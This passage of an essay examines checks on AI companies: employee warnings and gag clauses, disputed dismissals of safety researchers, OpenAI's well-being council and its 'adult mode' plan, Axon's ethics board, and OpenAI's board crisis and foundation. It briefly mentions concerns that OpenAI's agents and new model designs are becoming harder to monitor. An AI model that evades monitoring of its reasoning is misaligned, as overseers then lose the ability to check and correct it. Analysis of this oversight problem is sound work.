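On 4 June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested pay, and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. They also wanted a culture in which staff could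 discuss risks in public, provided that they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This request is the hardest for a company to grant, since the employee would judge whether the channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

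### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar clause remained in some of Google DeepMind's British contracts for another two years. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had supported a union drive there, resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. On 21 October 2026 she told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month over the military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for disclosures that British law protects, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch has said he complained formally about the clause in September and nothing changed.

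Other employees checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, so that their duty not to disparage the company ends when they leave. Existing contracts stayed the same. On 1 December Steinhorn reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that Google was looking to amend them retroactively, but there is no public confirmation that it has done so.

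A researcher who joins now can therefore criticise Google after leaving, but one who signed in 2024 has only an executive's promise not to enforce the clause. English courts sometimes hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights, but a former employee might have to defend a lawsuit to find out whether this one is binding. The promise also doesn't protect people who still work there. One employee told the Washington Post, as relayed by NDTV, that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff could raise concerns internally with senior leaders.

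By Kirsch's account, his formal complaint achieved nothing in September, while publicity produced a promise in nine days. But Google did not say exactly when it had changed the terms for new hires, so the complaint may have had some effect.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without paying for the training and strip out its safeguards. Detailed results from testing a model on biological weapons might help somebody make one. Rivals would like to know how a company trains its models. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may lose its legal claim as well as the information.

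Secrecy can also protect safety staff's access to information. If executives expect safety researchers to pass documents to outsiders, they may stop sharing those documents, and a safety team without raw test results is not much use. OpenAI made a similar point in October 2026, when it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

These are good reasons for confidentiality clauses, which restrict information, but they give little support to non-disparagement clauses, which restrict opinions, even those based on public facts. A mutual promise not to criticise may make sense when two sides settle a lawsuit and both want the quarrel to end, but it is harder to justify as a standard term for every researcher. Confidentiality clauses can also be too broad, if they cover nearly everything an employee learns at work. An employee who wants to warn the public must then guess which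 facts the company would sue or dismiss them for disclosing.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an organisation that tests AI models and had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

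Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for several months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts.

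On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that they had talked to directors and senior executives about their dealings with outside groups, and that they were not the source of a press article about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to continue letting its researchers talk openly with independent experts.

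OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that it agreed about monitorability. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement.

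Some of the evidence favours the company. It had put up with a good deal of public criticism from these people, which makes it less likely that it fired them for that sort of remark. Korbak had written that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. On the other hand, anyone who works with outside evaluators handles sensitive information every week, so the company could accuse almost any of them of mishandling it. OpenAI has also published no details that anyone could check. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to honour them, and that only a credible signal, such as a real sacrifice, could reassure the remaining staff.

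Nobody outside the dispute can currently establish who is right about the dismissals. If both sides agreed, an independent reviewer could read the file and publish a conclusion without the details. The researchers also asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with external organisations, which would help regardless of who is right. Until it does, their former colleagues have to guess what is allowed, and the cautious choice is to say less to METR.

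OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the leak was a pretext and that he had angered management by taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns led to his dismissal. In January 2026, it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, within weeks of her objecting to a planned adult-content feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

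Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove that a dismissal like Beiermeister's was retaliation, and that this is a warning to everyone who remains. They are right about the effect, because a justified dismissal and a pretext can look identical from outside, so the dismissal discourages objections either way. But a company also needs to be able to dismiss a person who has mistreated a colleague, even if that person recently opposed a product.

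Meta, like OpenAI, has faced such accusations. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about two employees, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who had given information to a Senate inquiry into child safety. They allege that Meta dismissed them for it (EIN Presswire, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks*, 2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

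An employee who expects to be penalised for speaking out may leave first and speak afterwards. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, did this on 8 September 2026. He said on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity would have vested. Giving up that money made him more believable, since nobody could say that he was promoting shares he owned, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He feared that competition would force it to, and according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he thought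 that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Curi writes that he "publicly blasted" Anthropic's safety practices, which seems too strong.

In this case the people who stayed became more outspoken, whereas on Hirschman's railway the departure of the keenest critics left the rest quieter. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kirsch, also posted warnings, and some employees urged their executives to pause development. Hirschman later described something similar in East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration encouraged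 those who remained to protest.

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. Coxon may have affected the timing, but The Irish Times describes employees at three companies meeting to discuss the danger from July onwards, after the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei had already argued for regulation. A safety researcher had also left Anthropic earlier in 2026, warning that the world was in peril, and no comparable wave of support followed. Coxon's resignation had influence largely because so many colleagues already agreed with him and the public had just been frightened. It got the chief executives to call for restraint in public, a smaller result than changing a release or a training run.

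Coxon also gave up fairly little by leaving. He was 27, had equity in another company, and had been in the job too briefly to have much internal influence to lose. His example may inspire someone with four years of unvested shares and a team that depends on her, but it may not be much use to her.

### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The laws also usually cover reports to an employer or an official rather than to the press, yet OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2026 changed their contracts after press coverage.

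| Law | What a worker may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Information tending to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or similar | Employer or regulator; the press only under stricter conditions |
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues able to deal with it |
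| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Employer, federal authorities or Congress |

Section 43J of the British act makes any term of a worker's agreement void so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure. The DeepMind clause therefore cannot stop someone from reporting a crime to a regulator, but it may still stop them from telling a newspaper that Google's military contracts are immoral. This is because a protected disclosure must contain information, and an opinion doesn't normally count. Liguori was worried about weapons that can kill people without enough human oversight, and a lawyer might argue that these endanger health and safety.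 She could not have known in advance whether a tribunal would accept that argument, and that uncertainty is itself a deterrent to speaking out.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees for protected reports, including reports of catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. It also requires the large developers among them to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. Korbak and his colleagues probably did such work, but METR is not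 among the permitted recipients of protected reports. They would have a better argument based on the concerns they had raised internally. If they could show that raising those concerns contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The European whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the burden of proof falls on the employer. Workers can't waive their rights under these rules, and they may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. But the report has to concern a breach of the AI Act, and the rules may be of little help to people employed in San Francisco or London.

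The American bill would fill the largest gap, because an employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger without showing that it broke any law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

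A rival draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also contains whistleblower protections. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, Californian employees could gain a federal right to report dangers but lose some of their existing protection under SB 53.

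## Advisory councils: who picks the members and what happens to their advice

An outside adviser has much less to fear from an AI company than an employee does. A psychology professor who annoys OpenAI keeps her university post and probably has no OpenAI shares to lose, so she can be blunt, and some advisers have been. But management decides when a council starts and ends, who sits on it, what it discusses, what its members see, and whether anyone else reads their advice.

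AI developers usually set up advisory councils after bad publicity. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, about a year after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google had responded to the protest with a set of AI principles, and it wanted outsiders to help apply them. OpenAI launched its well-being council less than two months after the family of a teenager who killed himself sued the company. A company in this position wants to reassure people quickly, so it is likely to choose members it already knows or whose names the public will recognise.

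### Choosing the members

Google chose eight people for its advisory council and planned four meetings for 2019. The members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it met.

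Google had a fair reason to want a prominent conservative, since a panel without one would have been easy to dismiss as partisan. But Google alone had picked the members, so when one proved unpopular, nobody else shared the blame. Employees had asked management to remove James, but it removed every member, and the employees gained no say over who should advise Google instead.

A company's choice of members can also shape a council's advice without any public dispute. Suppose 60% of a large field of experts oppose a product, and the company picks eight of them at random. Under the binomial distribution, there is a 59% chance that most of the panel, meaning at least five members, opposes the product.

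Now suppose the company first screens out 43 of the 60 opponents among every 100 experts, and nobody else. That leaves 57 people, of whom 17, or about 30%, are opposed. The chance of an opposed majority on a panel of eight falls to about 6%, even though every member is a real expert and gives an honest opinion.

| Share of the pool opposed | Chance that at least five of eight are opposed | Chance that all eight are opposed |
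|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | About 1 in 15,000 |
| 60% | 59% | About 1 in 60 |
| 90% | Over 99% | 43% |

An advisory panel can lean towards a product's supporters even if the company never asks candidates what they think of the product. The company may leave out people who have attacked it in the press. Others rule themselves out because they won't sign a confidentiality agreement or lend the company their name, and people who think a product shouldn't exist have little reason to spend their evenings improving it. The pool can shift a long way even if the managers who choose the panel are trying to be fair.

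### What the members may decide and see

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier divide the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions (including whether they bind the company), and its resources. They don't recommend a single best design. The choices depend on one another, because a board with independent funding and binding decisions can still have little influence if its responsibilities are narrow.

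Meta's Oversight Board has something of this problem. Meta, then called Facebook, set up the board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts the company had removed or left up. It paid for the board through a trust whose money it can't take back. It also chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, so the board is much stronger than an advisory council.

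The board can only make recommendations on policy, though. Meta must reply publicly, normally within 60 days, and by the board's count it has at least partly acted on most recommendations. But in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board could still order Meta to take down a particular post, but only under the new rules. It later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

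The board's access to information is also limited. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and Facebook then set a term of two years. While preparing the decision, the board sent Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Some of these concerned whether the site's design had made Trump's posts more visible, so the board lacked the information to judge Facebook's own part in the events.

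### Guessing what the boss thinks

Advisers may also have reason to shade their advice, even when management sincerely wants the truth. The economist Canice Prendergast showed why in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993). In his model, a manager asks a worker to find something out. She can't check the answer directly, so she judges the worker by how close his report comes to her own imperfect impression. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best to report what he found, because that is also his best guess at her impression. Once he gets a hint of her opinion, he does better by moving his report towards it.

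Suppose a researcher finds that 8% of a chatbot's heavy users become dependent on it, but he has heard that his manager expects about 2%. He may look careless if he reports 8%, so he reports 4% to look competent. The manager then takes the 4% as support for her own guess, and much of what he learned is lost. Rewarding him more for accuracy makes this worse, because she judges accuracy by how close his figure is to her guess. Prendergast concluded that a firm that badly needs honest reports may do better to tie pay less closely to assessed performance, even though workers will then make less effort.

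The model is about employees, so it applies only partly to a council. A company judges its advisers when it decides whom to invite back or whose research to fund, but an academic also cares what her colleagues think. If they dislike the product, she has a reason to criticize it. The model suggests an easy precaution against advisers saying what management wants to hear, which is to collect their advice before telling them what that is. OpenAI told its well-being council what it wanted before collecting advice, and the members objected anyway.

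### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI launched its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. It had been consulting many of the members informally since earlier that year, including on parental controls, so the lawsuit may have sped up the council's creation without being the original reason for it. Before the launch, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". It repeated the point in the launch announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), where it also promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings and said it would share what came out of the work. It did not promise to publish the council's advice or to explain any decision to reject it.

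Most members of OpenAI's wellness council were researchers in psychology and digital health. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that none specialised in suicide prevention, although dozens of specialists in that field had urged OpenAI the month before to consult people with that expertise. The member with the closest expertise was Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who found in a 2023 study that chatbots offering therapy detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. Robert Ross, a paediatrician by training, had already advised OpenAI's nonprofit commission.

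Their known opinions varied, and OpenAI had not picked only enthusiasts. Andrew Przybylski had published data against the claim that internet access harms mental health in general, and Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford, saw "great potential" in AI for mental health support. David Mohr had said in 2024 that AI was not close to being able to act as a therapist. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary had called the use of social AI among children and other vulnerable people a matter of "immense ethical concern".

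A few hours after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions. He said it would also allow "erotica for verified adults" (EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West* quotes the post). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* relays a Wall Street Journal report that he had given employees no warning and that the timing annoyed some of them. The council had held its first meeting the week before. Its eight experts were meant to help OpenAI think about emotional attachment to chatbots, so their advice would have been most useful on a product like this one.

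OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026. The members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead, and it kept working on the feature. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whom OpenAI dismissed that month, had also objected.

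Second-hand accounts of the Journal's report differ on how formal the opposition was. The Decoder writes that the council "voted unanimously" against adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the members were unanimous in warning about the risks. Engadget's is the weaker claim, because an expert can warn about a product and still accept it with better safeguards.

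Either way, the panel's unanimous opposition to erotica is hard to reconcile with strict screening. If only 30% of the pool had been against it, the chance of picking eight opponents would have been about 1 in 15,000. That calculation assumes that the members decided independently, and people in a meeting influence each other, but the chance is so small that the pool was probably quite hostile to the idea. OpenAI seems to have chosen the panel for other reasons, or before anyone thought to ask about erotica.

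The council was right to worry about minors. At one stage OpenAI's age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have meant treating about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

### How much the council had to do with the delay

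OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying that it wanted to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users" and that the feature was still coming. The Journal then revealed the council's opposition. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely, and OpenAI confirmed it.

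By then OpenAI had several reasons to stop. Its engineers had trouble training a model to produce legal erotica without also producing scenes of incest and bestiality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), and the company was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Some employees doubted that the project had much to do with benefiting humanity. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". That may have been the decisive objection, according to The Next Web. NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* had attributed the early March delay to competing priorities, internal caution and unresolved technical problems.

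OpenAI was also changing direction. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) connects the decision with a shift from risky consumer features to business customers, who bring in more dependable revenue. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, and nobody suggests that the eight well-being experts prompted that closure.

The timing suggests that the council was not the main cause of the indefinite hold. OpenAI had already missed its December launch date when it briefed the members in January. After hearing their objections, it carried on for roughly two months before postponing the feature again, and it still insisted that the feature would come. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes the indefinite hold to the concerns of employees and investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise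 red flags* does the same, and mentions the council's opposition as an earlier event.

The council may still have had some effect. OpenAI said in March that before making a product decision it wanted long-term research on "the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", and emotional dependence was one of the two dangers the council members had raised. The employees and investors who objected may also have borrowed the council's arguments, especially after the Journal published them. Any investor could see that the phrase "sexy suicide coach" would look terrible in a lawsuit. If so, the council had real influence, but through a leak rather than the procedure OpenAI had set up. Most likely, the council made it easier to stop a project that was already failing for other reasons.

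Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in early September 2026 ChatGPT was still restricting erotic content and OpenAI had set no launch date. The delay has lasted well beyond the few weeks a technical fault might explain. If the investors were right about the upside, it has also cost OpenAI little, so it doesn't show whether the company would listen to the council about a product that made a lot of money.

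By June 2026 OpenAI's launch page for the council listed six members. It no longer included Przybylski or Johansen, and it gave no explanation. Johansen now works for OpenAI, and its *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quotes her as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. She may well achieve more from inside, where she can see a product long before any council would. The Tennessee Valley Authority's farm experts also changed its policy after they joined it. But they had the backing of the land-grant colleges, whereas Johansen reports to a manager at OpenAI and most likely owns some equity in the company.

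In the same announcement, OpenAI says it works with more than 260 mental health experts as well as with the psychological association. Having so many advisers probably improves the product, but it also leaves the company free to choose which of them to consult and makes it less dependent on the goodwill of any small group of them.

### Axon and the resignations

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, created an ethics board in 2018 with members from universities, civil liberties work and policing. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough and made more mistakes with some groups than others. Axon agreed and said it would not sell the feature.

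In the spring of 2022, Axon consulted its advisory board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board advised against it by eight votes to four. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to develop Taser drones that could be stationed in schools and linked to live surveillance. The board had not reviewed that plan, and Axon went ahead with the announcement although members had asked it to hold back.

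Three days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. He said in the same statement that he regretted that some members had chosen to withdraw before the company could answer their questions. Nine of them publicly announced their resignations together the next day, and the press covered the drone plan and the resignations as one story. The resignations had more effect than the board's vote, but the members could resign only once. Axon later set up another advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Axon had followed the 2019 advice for six years, and most of the people who gave it were no longer advising the company when it changed course.

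### Advice that doesn't bind

Companies reply that they never claimed the advice was binding, and that it can be useful anyway. Advisers meet a few times a year and see only part of the business. They aren't liable if a decision goes wrong, and nobody elected them. A company may also share more with a group it can overrule. If a council could veto products, management would have good reason to bring it only finished plans and carefully prepared figures, and lobbyists would take an interest in who joined it.

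Members of OpenAI's council helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a child seems to be in distress, and they influenced the tone of those messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits experts from the council, among others, with helping on a "trusted contact" feature for adults. These changes are worthwhile and might matter a great deal to a particular family, and no one needed a veto to achieve them.

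All of these examples concern how to build something OpenAI had already decided to build. Such advice improves the product and seldom requires the company to give up much, so we would expect a company to accept it whether or not it cared about being held in check. Accepting advice not to build something is a harder test. The best example among these councils is Axon's refusal to sell face recognition in 2019, though the product didn't yet work well. Management had already committed to adult mode and the drones, and both companies went ahead at first and stopped only when other pressures added to the advisers' objections.

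The reply also doesn't explain why the advice should be secret. Meta has to respond publicly to its board's recommendations but can reject them, so a company can make a disagreement public and still keep the final decision. OpenAI made its announcement about trusted contacts on 27 February 2026, about a month after the council had objected to adult mode. The public learned of the objection in March, from the Wall Street Journal.

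## Boards and trusts with legal power over management

OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode, but unlike a board of directors, it could not dismiss the executives who wanted it. A board appoints the chief executive, may ask for any document in the company, and can remove a chief executive who misleads it. Courts can enforce these powers if necessary. A board has influence even when it never uses its power of removal, because a sensible chief executive will avoid provoking it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of the board's power to people with a duty to the public, and DeepMind's founders tried to do the same inside Google.

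Boards and trusts can still fail to control a company despite their legal power over management. Directors with a public mission are normally part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from management. They can change who runs the company, but they can't order its engineers to stay, its investors to keep funding it or its suppliers to provide computing power.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

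OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's directors kept control, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission would come before profit. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

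Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Late on Sunday the directors instead named Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new AI research team (The Christian Science Monitor, *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*, 2023). Employees then began signing a letter threatening to follow him. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had offered everyone at the company a job (City AM, *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*). They wanted the whole board to resign and asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd (Mobile World Live).

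About 500 OpenAI employees initially signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Sutskever, a board member, was among them, which left three directors resisting the demand.

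Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Hundreds of people seldom resign together, because each worries that the others will stay. With the offer, anyone who left could expect to have the same boss and most of the same colleagues, and Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that the company would match their pay. The directors risked controlling a company with almost no staff while its researchers did the same work at Microsoft, where no non-profit could supervise them. Holding out might therefore have served the mission worse than giving in.

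They settled late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chairman, with the economist Larry Summers as the third director. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for. In March 2024 he rejoined the board along with three new directors. By then the law firm WilmerHale had finished the investigation. OpenAI published only a summary, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

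Together, employees had defeated the body legally meant to represent the public. Whether this harmed the public depends partly on why the directors acted. Fortune (2026) says they reportedly acted partly over safety, which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's summary. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, the distinction between trust and safety matters less than it seems, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

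### Why the staff signed

The most obvious reason for employees to sign was money, because the crisis had endangered their pending share sale, which went ahead a few months after Altman's return. But OpenAI had grown quickly in 2023, so many signatories probably had little vested equity to sell that autumn. They may have been thinking about the future value of their shares, or about keeping their jobs.

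Loyalty to Altman is harder to measure. Many employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which is praise for colleagues at least as much as for him. Some later told Business Insider that nobody really wanted to work at Microsoft, and that they had felt pressure to sign. That pressure is plausible given the order in which people signed. Roughly 240 of the 747 signed after most of their colleagues had, when a missing name was becoming conspicuous and one more signature would change nothing, so the early signatures are better evidence of what people believed.

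The letter complained mainly about the directors' conduct. Its signatories wrote that the board had never produced written evidence for its allegations, and that it had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That position is legally defensible, because a charity's directors may close a project that no longer serves its purpose, but it was a disastrous message to 770 people who had just lost their chief executive without an explanation.

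Sutskever's signature helps distinguish between these explanations. He later testified that he had compiled much of the case against Altman, so ignorance of the board's reasons can't explain why he signed. Loyalty is also an unlikely explanation, since he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. He said at the time that he had never meant to harm the company, which suggests he feared its collapse, but he also owned a great deal of equity, and he is only one person. The board's silence probably made the other signatories more afraid of a collapse, because it gave them no reason to accept the risk. Those with equity also had more to lose.

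The directors had some reason to say so little. Some of their evidence came from executives who still worked under Altman, and Toner has said that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of its plans. But the board might have won with better preparation, and secrecy prevented the directors from lining up a successor whom the staff would accept or learning how Microsoft would respond. Mira Murati, whom they first named as interim chief executive, soon sided with the employees.

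The independent boards of OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's both turned out to be weaker than their legal documents suggested. After the Ben & Jerry's board took a stand against selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money from its owner, Unilever. Unilever got round the board in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee. At OpenAI, most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within five days. Some lawyers, however, think that such boards have too much power. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that the Ben & Jerry's board could harm Unilever as much as it liked, and that nobody could easily remove its members. Before OpenAI adopted a similar structure, he had assumed that no one would copy such an "ill-considered arrangement".

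### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In May 2024, days after it broke up the Superalignment team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman sat on the committee with the directors Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and that it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, the board reconstituted the committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and it gained the authority to delay a release. Unlike many of the bodies described so far, the committee became stronger after its creation.

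OpenAI had planned a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also involved. Under their pressure, OpenAI abandoned the plan in 2025. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under state law the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in this case means all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta are also elected, so voters can remove them, though only in their own states.

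The new structure dates from October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N, in the public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose, and the people whom its conduct affects, alongside shareholders' profits. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out what the foundation can do:

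- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- It must approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company, and most new kinds of stock that carry a vote for directors.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

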